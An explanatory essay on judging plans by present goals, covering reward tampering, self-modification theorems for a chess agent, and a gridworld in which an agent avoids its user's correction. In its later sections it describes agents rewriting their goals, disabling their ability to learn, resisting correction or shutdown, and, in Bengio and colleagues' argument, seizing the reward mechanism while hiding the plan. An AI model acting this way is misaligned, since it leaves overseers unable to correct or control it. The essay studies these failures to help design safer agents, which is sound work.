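# Judging future plans by present beliefs, and the cost of resisting learning

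## What it means to judge a plan by present beliefs

Judging a plan by present beliefs means evaluating everything it may lead to by the goals one has while planning, or by one's current opinion of what those goals ought to be. Most people do this without noticing, since their goals hardly change between making a plan and living with its results. It becomes a problem when the goals may change. A student who picks a career at eighteen may still be in it at forty, with different tastes. A company may retrain an AI system in the middle of a long task. Should the plan serve the goals held at the start or those held at the end? Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on this question, in different terms.

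The terms used here come mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a company or a robot vacuum cleaner. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each whole history of events, and the agent tries to make the total large. Economists and philosophers usually call much the same thing a utility function. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the agent may meet. The vacuum cleaner's reward function might give one point per clean room, and its policy might be to start in the hall and go back to the charger whenever the battery runs low.

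When the machine plans several steps ahead, whether the hall is a good place to start depends on what it does next, so it has to predict its own later moves to compare first moves. With a fixed reward function this is simple in principle, because the machine will choose its later moves for the same goal as its first.

An agent may also be unsure what it should aim at. Suppose the vacuum cleaner assigns a 70 per cent probability to its owner caring about clean floors and 30 per cent to the owner caring about quiet. Those probabilities are its belief about which reward function is right. If running the motor at noon earns a point under the clean-floor function and loses a point under the quiet function, the agent's *reward estimate* is the average, 0.7 minus 0.3, or 0.4. Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind in 2011. *Value learning*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his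 suggestion of a pool of possible utility functions whose probabilities depend on the agent's interactions so far.

### Whose goals, and whose choices

When the reward function may change between steps, the planner has two separate choices to make. It must choose whether to score the future by today's reward function or by the one the agent will have by then. It must also choose whether to predict what the agent would do if it stayed as it is or what its changed later self will do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tabulates the possible answers for programs that can rewrite their own goals, but nothing in the scheme is specific to programs.

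Let R₁ be the reward function in force at step 1, R₂ the one at step 2, and so on, and let s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the states that follow the first action. An ordinary reward-seeking agent picks that action to make R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + R₄(s₄) large. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function picks it to make R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + R₁(s₄) large. At step 2, this agent will switch to R₂ to judge everything still ahead. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-RF optimization, where "RF" means reward function; a plainer name is *current-reward optimisation*. The idea is still used, for instance in a training safeguard by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, who call it "current utility optimization".

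*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives an everyday example. It is one o'clock, and after a morning's work Pettigrew would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he has logged on he will want thirty, and that his old preference will come back as soon as he logs off. At one o'clock he ranks five minutes first, no social media second and thirty minutes last. At five past, if he is online, he ranks thirty minutes first, five second and none last.

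Pettigrew gives only the rankings. Numbers make it easier to compare all the combinations, and any that preserve the order will do for illustration. Suppose that at one o'clock five minutes online is worth 10, none 6 and thirty minutes 2. Once he is online, thirty minutes is worth 10, five minutes 8 and none 1. If he never logs on, his values don't change, so staying off is worth 6 in every row below.

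| Who scores the future | Whose choices the agent predicts | Forecast if he logs on | Decision and result | Attitude to a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's self | Today's self | Five minutes, worth 10 | Logs on; stays thirty minutes | Indifferent |
| Today's self | Later self | Thirty minutes, worth 2 | Stays off | Resists it |
| Later self | Later self | Thirty minutes, worth 10 | Logs on; stays thirty minutes | Welcomes a goal that is easier to satisfy |
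| Later self | Today's self | Five minutes, worth 8 | Logs on; stays thirty minutes | Welcomes a goal that is easier to satisfy |

A *TI-ignoring* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) uses today's reward function both to score a plan and to predict what its later self will do. It logs on expecting to stay for five minutes and gets the outcome it wanted least. A *TI-considering* agent also scores the plan by today's reward function, but it foresees that its later self will act on a different one, so it stays off. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Pettigrew points out that it is only a partial success, because it avoids the worst outcome without reaching the best.

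Pettigrew could get close to the best outcome by interfering with his later self. At 12:59 he could install an app that cuts him off after five minutes. He gets 10 points with the app, minus whatever he gives up to have it, and 6 without it, so on these numbers he should be willing to give up anything less than 4 points for it. The TI-ignoring agent sees no use for the app because it expects to log off anyway.

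Ignoring the problem can be a merit in a machine, though it looks foolish in a person. If the change comes from an engineer's correction instead of a craving for another twenty-five minutes, the TI-considering agent has the same reason to block the correction that Pettigrew has to install the app. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. The TI-ignoring agent does not resist the correction because it wrongly forecasts its own behavior.

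One reason to score a plan by the later self's preferences is that the later self has to live with the result. But the score depends on which later moment the planner chooses. At 1:31, the old preferences are back and thirty minutes on social media is worth 2 again, so a planner who scored by that moment would agree with the planner of one o'clock. A worse problem arises when the agent's own actions can shape its later reward function, because the easiest way to get a high score may then be to acquire a goal that anything would satisfy.

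### Tampering, time inconsistency and lock-in

*Reward tampering* means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. In one hypothetical case from the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own, and replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. In another, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving without having gone there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no more reason to play the human's games.

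Not every unintended way of getting reward is tampering. If the designers carelessly gave a high score to a useless state and the agent goes there, the reward process has worked as built, and the fault lies in the scores. Changing the reward function isn't always tampering either, since user corrections are part of the process. But an agent can tamper by preventing a change, as when it takes a detour to avoid the user so that no correction can happen.

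This last point complicates the case for current-reward optimisation. Scoring plans by today's function removes the appeal of the self-written update, because the enormous rewards under the new function are never counted. It does not by itself remove the appeal of the GPS bug, which leaves the function unchanged but gives it a false position. And if the agent also forecasts its later self accurately, it has a motive for the other sort of tampering, keeping the user away.

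*Time inconsistency* is making a plan now that one's later self will not want to carry out. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe it as an agent changing its plan over time. This can happen without anyone altering the agent. A comment under the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a pleasure-seeker who only ever cares about the next three years. The pleasure-seeker takes out a loan due in three years and starts spending it. Two years later, the pleasure-seeker still follows the same rule, but the next three years now include the repayment, and the fun ends.

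*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That explanation fits a person who logs on for five minutes and stays for thirty. It is a worse fit for a person who stays off because he foresees this. He predicts his own behavior perfectly, but he would still prefer to log on and then log off, and he can't count on himself to follow that plan. Better forecasting spares him the surprise without resolving the conflict between his present and later selves.

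*Lock-in* is the lasting entrenchment of the values held at one moment, including mistaken ones. The term is most common in discussions of whole societies. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the far future, adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Escape need not be impossible under this definition, since people in power might be able to change their values but never do so. The essay also suggests that an individual, such as a religious zealot, might choose to use good enough technology to make their own faith immune to any future evidence. This would be like installing Pettigrew's app with no uninstall button, and it may be an excellent choice judged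 by the zealot's present beliefs.

Lock-in is worse when the present values are more likely to need changing. Hudson lists three reasons why developers might want to change an AI agent's goal: they specified it wrongly, the agent learned a correct specification badly, or the goal they want has changed. An agent that judges plans by its present goal and guards that goal well will keep the wrong goal in all three cases.

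### Two readings of "present beliefs"

So far the agent has had one reward function at a time. When its beliefs are spread over several candidate reward functions, "scoring by present beliefs" is ambiguous. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) warns that it is easy to go wrong here without realising it.

On one reading, the agent takes today's average over the candidate rewards and applies it to every future, including those in which it will have learned which candidate is right. On the other reading, it uses its full present belief, which includes what it would conclude from each possible answer. The vacuum cleaner gives 70 per cent probability to clean floors being the goal, but it also already believes that if the owner tells it to be quiet, then quiet is the goal.

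The frozen estimate and the full belief differ only in how they weight each candidate reward function *u* when scoring a possible future *w*. The frozen estimate sums P(*u*) × *u*(*w*) over all the candidates. The full belief sums P(*u* | *w*) × *u*(*w*), where P(*u* | *w*) is the probability that *u* is right given everything that happens in *w*, including what the agent is told there.

*Value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out which, for a small penalty. Its designers have built it so that the customer's location determines whether the correct reward function is the one for delivering to the home or the one for delivering to the workplace. If the drone's possible futures are scored by its frozen 50-50 estimate, the two addresses are equally good even after it learns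 where the customer is, so finding out seems to bring nothing but the penalty. If they are scored by its full belief instead, the future in which it learns the address and flies there is clearly the best.

As the post acknowledges, treating the customer's location as a question of values is needlessly indirect. If the designers had instead treated it as an ordinary fact, with a single reward function for getting the sandwich to the customer, even a drone with a frozen estimate would have given up some reward to look. Freezing removes the value of learning what to want, but it preserves the *value of information* about the world, which is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing.

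Armstrong concludes that an agent that judges its future actions by its current values will generally resist changes to those values. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how this might happen in a system that learns its goals from examples. The system currently gives high ratings to a world full of cheap animatronic dolls that mimic happy people. It can predict that more training examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer dolls. If it can also delete the part of itself that learns from examples, its current ratings may well favour doing so, because they treat learning only as something that will later change them. Everitt and colleagues propose in their 2021 paper that an agent should instead optimise the predicted output of its current learning process, which they regard as a generalisation of current-reward optimisation. Such an agent still judges plans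 by a present standard, but that standard is its current way of learning, which allows its conclusions to change.

Pettigrew's lunch break shows how this affects a planner's resistance. Suppose that at five past one he wants thirty minutes online because he has just read that his two o'clock meeting is off. At one o'clock he would have agreed that this news makes a longer break reasonable, so his full belief already supports the change. If he wants thirty minutes only because the feed is hard to put down, he has learned nothing that he would have accepted at one o'clock as a reason. He would resist both changes equally if he judged them by a frozen estimate, but only the second if he judged them by his full belief.

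How much an agent loses by resisting learning therefore depends largely on which reading a critic or designer has in mind. The complaint is close to decisive against the frozen estimate, since such an agent sees no point in asking what it should want, even when asking has no downside. The full belief escapes that complaint, but it can only be as good as the agent's present opinion about what counts as evidence, and an agent that mistakes a sound correction for noise will ignore it. An agent that can foresee which way an answer will go may also still have reason to avoid the question or to put it to somebody else. And some changes of goal do not look like learning. A new parent who comes to care more about family than about friends may not have discovered a fact that was there all along, in which case it is unclear what the earlier belief should have been about. Pettigrew asks of such choices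 "which set of preferences should I use?" and notes that one might think standard decision theory gives no answer.

An agent such as a chess program, a shopper or a prospective parent may be able to see that its goals could change. If it scores its plans by what it believes now, how much harm does it avoid, and how much correction does it give up? Could a rule between always and never doing this keep most of the protection while giving up less correction?

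## A chess program that can rewrite its own goal

An AI agent plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3", and the interface returns the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts commands that edit the agent's own program. One of these, setAgentUtility("return 1"), replaces the agent's goal with one that rates every outcome as perfect. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues use this example to work out which kinds of agent would type the command.

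The paper calls the agent's goal a *utility function* and uses "reward" only for the number that the interface sends. The distinction is useful here because the command changes the utility function but not the interface's rewards. The agent's original utility function, u₁, returns the latest reward. After the command, the utility function always returns 1.

In the paper's model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step, so the agent can rewrite its goal at any step without giving up a move. This exaggerates what a real program could do, but it is useful because if an agent that can always rewrite its goal chooses to keep it, an agent with fewer opportunities should too.

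The agent also discounts the future. Utility that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Utility is at most 1 per step, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10.

### Three ways to value the command

Let h₁ be the history after one step, h₂ the history after two, and so on, and let u₂ and u₃ be the utility functions in force at steps 2 and 3. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which value a first action as follows:

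- Hedonistic: E_now[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- Ignorant: E_now[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
- Realistic: E_real[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

E is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The agent computes E_now by predicting its later moves as if its present policy will still choose them, and E_real by predicting them from whatever policy will actually be in force at the time, after any rewriting.

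The hedonistic agent wants each future moment to look good to the agent it will be then. The ignorant agent is the same as the TI-ignoring agent, and the realistic agent is the same as the TI-considering agent, which foresees how a rewrite will change its behavior.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, so a lifetime of it is worth 6. Once the command has taken effect, all moves are equally good under the new goal, so the agent plays at random and earns 0.1 per step. If it types the command alongside a good first move, it actually collects 0.6 for that move and rewards worth 0.9 for everything after it, a total of 1.5.

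| Agent | Value of just playing | Value of playing and typing the command | What it does | Chess rewards it really collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it | 1.5 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 1.5 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses | 6 |

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper generalizes the top row. For a hedonistic agent, no policy beats one that always switches to the utility function that returns 1. Under that policy, every term in the sum is 1 whatever moves the agent plays, so the total is 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible. The same result holds if the agent forecasts its later behavior correctly, so it would rewrite its goal even knowing that its chess was about to collapse.

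Such an agent's next move is less certain. In Everitt and colleagues' worst case, the machine's only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving perfect scores, and it could be hard to stop. They also allow for a milder outcome, in which it is indifferent to being shut down. Ring and Orseau had already described a special case of the worse outcome in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their reward-seeking agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it overwrite its incoming signals with any values it chooses. Its environment may replace its program with a "simpleton" that sets the signal to zero. Only the original program keeps the reward at its maximum, so the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

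The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself (Theorem 15). Suppose two plans make the same moves on the board and differ only in one rewrite. The agent uses its present policy to forecast what follows each plan, so it expects the same games and scores the plans equally. It has no reason to type the command and none to avoid it. The danger is that it may modify itself by accident. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in the paper's broad sense, since it will choose its later actions differently. An ignorant rover expects to go on choosing them as it does now, so it doesn't count that damage against a route that leads into the rock.

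By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by u₁, every policy it later rewrites itself into will also choose actions that are optimal by u₁. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen well up to some move, and consider a rewrite that would make its successor play worse after at least one possible reply from the interface. The agent gives every possible reply some probability, so even one mistake lowers the expected total. Making the same move on the board and keeping the old policy would score higher, so an agent that picks the best action won't choose the rewrite. Its successor is therefore as good as the original, and the same argument applies at the next move.

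The realistic agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as speeding up its calculations. It may even adopt a policy that would play terribly in positions it will never reach, because the guarantee covers only the histories its own choices lead to.

Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this is "nearly tautological". They measure an agent's performance by u₁, and the realistic agent by definition chooses actions to maximize expected u₁, so its good performance is unsurprising. The more informative result is that its successors also perform well, even though the agent can replace itself at every step.

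The proofs for the ignorant and realistic agents rely on an assumption called *modification independence*. The agent's utility functions and its beliefs about the world may depend on what it did and observed, but not on the record of its rewrites. A rewrite by itself therefore earns no bonus or penalty, and it affects the world only through the actions it leads to. A designer could instead make the utility function penalize all self-modification, but then the agent would lose useful changes along with dangerous ones, and it may be hard to write a rule that separates them. Theorem 16 shows that no such rule is necessary. The assumption excludes worlds in which other people can read the agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly.

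The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what the command does. A realistic agent that mistook the command for a harmless string could still type it.

Theorem 16 also doesn't rule out cheating of the kind that the self-driving car's GPS bug allowed. The agent could hack the chessboard program to send a reward of 1 after every move, which is a perfect result by u₁. Ring and Orseau calculate that a reward-seeking agent that would average a reward of r without their delusion box will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2−r) to the box existing, and possibly sooner. If honest play earns 0.6 per step, that threshold is about 71 per cent.

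In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes the same weakness in a chess robot with an internal counter of the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to maximize the counter, it can increase the number without playing, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games in the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) turns this distinction into a design in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings and calculates its utility from the model rather than directly from its observations. In one of his toy examples, the agent predicts an on/off variable that the world resets at random every fourth step. An agent that watches the variable scores 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for one that feeds itself false observations, so the agent has a reason to keep watching. Hibbard gives two such examples of agents avoiding self-delusion, but no proof for a broad class of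 agents.

### Where the argument came from

The rule that a program should judge changes to its goal by its current goal predates these formulas. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. Before it makes a change, it must prove that the change will bring more utility than keeping the current code and continuing the search. It may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A Gödel machine whose goal was to win at chess could not prove that replacing its utility function with "return 1" would help it win, so it would not make the change.

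Under a standard of proof, the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point to a difficulty in setting this standard. An agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too weak cannot approve even obviously good changes. Theorem 16 avoids this difficulty by assuming an ideal agent that can calculate the expected value of any successor.

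Omohundro (2007) makes a much broader claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, without the mathematics. He argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions, whatever their designers intended, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. In his talk, he gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist might persuade to burn books. Omohundro (2013) applies the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* to a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist the change because it would lead to playing less chess.

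Omohundro's argument fits the realistic agent well, but not the hedonistic agent, which abandons its goal at the first opportunity, or the ignorant agent, which may change its goal without foreseeing the effects. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the drive to preserve a goal arises only in an agent that foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its current utility function. Whether almost all advanced systems will have this drive therefore depends on how many of them will plan this way, which the theorems do not establish.

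Omohundro lists three exceptions in the talk. A system might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as keeping the stored value at zero. It might delete rarely used parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a taste for revenge and tell its opponents, so that they are afraid to attack it. In his 2013 article he adds cases in which a system is under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases the rewrite has effects that modification independence rules out, because they go beyond the system's own later choices. The systems still judge by their present goals, which happen to favor a change.

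Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the argument as his Proposition 4. He built on a model by Orseau and Ring in which an agent picks the program with the highest expected value to run at the next step. Their model did not specify what happens when several programs tie, so Hibbard added a rule that the agent keeps its current policy unless another is strictly better, reasoning that changing would take effort and bring no improvement. He then proved that the agent never changes its policy. A strictly better replacement would have to choose better than the original after some later observation, which is impossible because the original already chooses the best available option after every observation.

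For an ignorant agent every rewrite is a tie, so under Hibbard's rule about ties it too would never change, even though it doesn't know what a rewrite would do to it. Without the rule, it might make itself useless. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because a rewrite that damages its later play is not a tie. Theorem 16 therefore covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, whereas Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy leaves itself alone. The stronger result is better for safety, because a designer who knows only that a safe optimal policy exists can't be sure that the agent will use it.

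### What the realistic agent gives up

Everitt and colleagues name three problems with the realistic agent. One is that if the designers specified u₁ wrongly and want to replace it, the agent will resist for the same reason it refuses the command. Their model contains no designer who could replace u₁, so this is an inference from the theorem.

The agent may also stop itself from learning what its goal should be. Suppose the chess program is 60 per cent sure that its owner wants chess and 40 per cent sure that the owner wants checkers, and the owner will tell it tomorrow. The right game is worth 1 and the wrong game 0, so under its present beliefs the program values a game of chess at 0.6 and a game of checkers at 0.4. If it keeps its ability to learn, it expects to play chess with probability 0.6 and checkers with probability 0.4, which it values at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it deletes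 that ability and always plays chess, it expects 0.6. It therefore deletes the ability, although waiting would have guaranteed the owner the right game.

Soares doubts that designers could prevent this by putting the learning code in a protected section, because a system powerful enough to understand itself might get around the protection. He would prefer a system that gives a low rating to any action that removes its ability to learn, but he knew of no complete proposal for one.

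The problem arises only if learning replaces u₁. Dewey's value learner avoids it by using its full belief instead of a frozen estimate, so waiting for the owner's answer is worth 1, while always playing chess is still worth 0.6. *Value learners and wireheading* points out that a rule for choosing among utility functions based on past events is itself one utility function over histories. That function can serve as u₁ from the start, and it never changes when the program hears from its owner, so by Theorem 16 the program now has a reason to keep its ability to learn.

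This answer is convincing for an ideal agent that can evaluate whole futures, but practical programs must take shortcuts. The same post describes an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, say ten. Its next self will also look ten steps ahead, and so will care about an eleventh step that the present self ignores. The agent would therefore like to rewrite itself to look nine steps ahead next time, then eight, and so on. Even if a designer set the ten-step limit just to save computing time, the agent would defend it as if it were part of the goal.

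The third problem is exploration. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover that it is wrong, so designers often make it try other things. The agent may occasionally act at random, or pick one of its hypotheses at random and act for a while as if it were true. This usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimates, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

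The program would still run some experiments. Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine can choose an experiment when it expects the information to be worth the effort, even if the result later turns out to be useless. But the program would drop experiments that seem worthless by its present beliefs, including those meant to protect it if those beliefs are wrong. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that cares only about keeping its code intact and comes to suspect that a certain action will delete the code for one step. Once it thinks this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the action is safe from then on.

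## A gridworld agent whose reward settings can be changed

The theorems about the chess program leave out the designer, so they cannot show what happens when somebody tries to correct the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues include that person in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. Their example is a *gridworld*, a simple computer game in which an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The board has two rocks and a diamond, and the user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out of it.

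| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Agent | Wall | Goal | Goal |
| 2 | | User | | Goal | Goal |
| 3 | | | Diamond | Rock | |
| 4 | Rock switch | | | | Rock |
| 5 | Diamond switch | | | | |

The positions come from the paper. The goal area has four squares, as in DeepMind's *AI safety gridworlds*, the published code for another version of the game. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from an adjacent square. It can't pull objects or push them into each other or into walls.

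At every step the agent receives this reward:

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The squares a4 and a5 are switches, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its switch. If the agent steps on the user's square, both settings change to what the user wants, which is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with both settings reversed, so the agent earns a point for each rock and loses one for the diamond.

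Everitt and colleagues count two behaviors as tampering here: stepping on a switch and walking around the user.

### The path through the switches

A standard agent tries to collect as much reward as it can under whatever settings are in force at the time. Its best plan is to get both settings to +1 and then push everything into the goal area, which earns 3 points per step. Leaving the settings alone and collecting the rocks would earn 2. By the user's standard, the first plan is worth −1 per step, because it puts two rocks and one diamond in the goal area.

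The agent can do this quickly by walking over the user, which corrects both settings, and then going to a4 to flip the rock setting back. This undoes only the half of the correction that would lose it points. It must then stay off b2, because another visit would make rocks worth negative points again.

Everitt and colleagues analyze this with a *causal influence diagram*. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the same kind of drawing to compare many proposals for safe AI. The diagram has a node for each action, state and reward, and arrows run from causes to effects. To look for tampering, one follows the arrows from an action to a reward. In the gridworld there are two sorts of path:

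- action → positions of the rocks and diamond → reward
- action → settings → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by moving objects, and the path through the settings is the tampering path. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its rewards. But such a path doesn't guarantee a reason, because it shows only that influence is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. The paper's Claim 1 is therefore only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues as a means to reward.

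*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further, arguing that under mild assumptions the policy with the highest long-run reward is to seize the reward mechanism and give oneself the maximum at every step. A real reward is a number in the memory of a computer, which is part of the world in which a general-purpose agent acts, although reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism outside the agent's environment, where no action can reach it. Honest work can't match the reward from seizing the mechanism, because it earns reward only when the agent manages to satisfy a request. The agent would also need to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, which in the gridworld only requires avoiding one square but in the real world could involve hiding the plan until the agent is strong enough to carry it out.

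The argument is about what is optimal for an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question. If it does, greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to find the switch.

### Planning by today's settings

Designers could try to lock or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. They would rather remove the agent's motive to tamper with the function, and current-reward optimisation is one way to do that. The agent can't change the settings it plans by, because they were there before it acted, and it gains nothing by changing later ones to get a higher score. The agent must be able to look up what its reward function would give in situations it only imagines.

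In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on an earlier version of the game, in which the agent could change the rewards by pushing words around the board, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard agent soon learned to tamper with the rewards. A current-reward agent, which left the words alone, collected less reward but did much better at the intended task of gathering diamonds. It had learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and it maximized whichever the words currently rewarded.

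That is evidence that the design stops an agent from tampering to raise its own score. The game didn't test correction, because it began with the right reward and there was nothing to fix. DeepMind's code also starts with the right settings and has no user's square.

When the starting settings are wrong, much depends on how the agent forecasts its later behavior. The old tampering path has gone, but another one is open:

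action → later settings → later actions → positions → reward by today's settings

A TI-considering agent takes this path into account. If the user corrects the agent, it will later gather the diamond, which loses points under its current reward settings. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the path didn't exist.

The map is small enough to calculate what each agent expects. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps, the maximum in DeepMind's suite. The agent's shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's square. If nothing changed its goal, the agent could get one rock into the goal area after 6 moves and the other after 11, for 95 + 90 = 185 points. Walking around the user delays both rocks by two moves and lowers the total to 181. If the agent crosses the square and then acts on the corrected settings, it can get the diamond into the goal area after 8 moves. The original settings would then give −1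 for each of the remaining 93 steps.

| | Across the user's square | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent's forecast | −93 | 181 |
| TI-ignoring agent's forecast | 185 | 181 |
| What really follows, by the user's settings | 93 | −181 |

The TI-considering agent therefore walks around the user and spends the game with rocks in the goal area. The TI-ignoring agent takes the short way to the rocks and steps on the user's square, which changes its reward settings to favor the diamond. Both choices match the paper's description of how the optimal agents behave.

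After the pushing ends, the TI-considering agent's work is worth −2 per step to the user, which is worse than the −1 from the standard agent that cheats. Unlike the chess program's goal, this agent's goal was not worth protecting.

A TI-considering agent also has to calculate more than a TI-ignoring one. It works backwards from the last step, finding what its later self would do under every possible setting before it chooses an earlier move. A TI-ignoring agent picks the plan with the highest total reward under its present settings, without predicting how they will change.

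### What the two guarantees assume

Claim 2 in the paper is that a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it, in this sense, still allows the agent to accept a new function if every policy that is best under the new one is also best under the old one, as when somebody doubles all the rewards. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function. Claim 2 rests on three assumptions, which together make up the modification independence of the 2016 paper. Claim 3 rests on only two of them.

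Both claims require the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A reward function that other people can read is not private. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might change such a function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. For example, if a guard at the goal area admitted only agents with the diamond setting at +1, even a TI-ignoring agent that wants rocks would have a reason to visit the user, because it would expect to walk past the guard and carry on pushing rocks.

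Both claims also require the function to be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the positions of the rocks and the diamond, not the later settings. If today's function also gave a point for every step with the diamond switch at +1, both kinds of agent would have a reason to flip the switch to +1 and leave it there.

Only Claim 2 requires the function to be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can learn nothing about how the world works from the settings. If the user reacts to a wrong setting by hurrying to the most valuable diamonds, a TI-considering agent might flip a switch just to see where the user goes. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it plans as though its later self will not look at the new settings.

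These assumptions are easy to state for a board with 25 squares. An AI system that works among people will often violate at least the first, because those people may learn something about its goals. The paper notes that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and treats them as things to check case by case.

### If the user stood somewhere else

The TI-ignoring agent reaches the good outcome without aiming for it. It starts at b1, with a wall to its right and the user directly below. Any rock it might head for is further down and to the right, so every shortest route begins with a step onto the user's square. The only other way out is through the empty corner at a1, which adds two moves.

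If the user were in that corner and b2 were empty, the shortest route to the rocks would no longer meet the user, and the agent would lose 4 of its 185 points by making a detour to be corrected. It would therefore go straight down, push in both rocks and leave them there. The result for the user would be −185, slightly worse than what the TI-considering agent achieved by running away. Claim 3 would still be true because the agent would not try to avoid correction, though it would also have no reason to ask for it.

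The result for the switches depends on the map in the same way. Everitt and colleagues report that the optimal TI-ignoring agent leaves the switches alone. This is true when the switches are on the left edge, out of the agent's way. If the rock switch replaced the user at b2, the agent would step on it. Both settings would then be −1, and the agent would later try to keep the goal area empty. The TI-considering agent would walk around the switch, just as it walked around the user.

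A TI-ignoring agent therefore accepts changes from any source that happens to be on its route. This is better than resisting changes if the user can come to the agent, as an engineer can usually go to a machine to install an update. It helps much less if the agent has to report its own doubts, because an agent that plans only by its current settings has none.

The user may also correct the settings late. In this example, the user starts in the corner, then walks over and fixes the settings after the agent's sixth move, when it has just pushed the first rock from d3 to d2. The agent now loses a point per step because of that rock. It goes right to e3, up to e2 and then left, which pushes the rock out of the goal area to c2. After nine moves the goal area is empty again, and the agent can get the diamond in by the eighteenth move, ten moves later than if the user had corrected the settings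 at the first step. This is a plain case of time inconsistency, since the agent does a job and then undoes it, although each move was the best one under the settings it had at the time.

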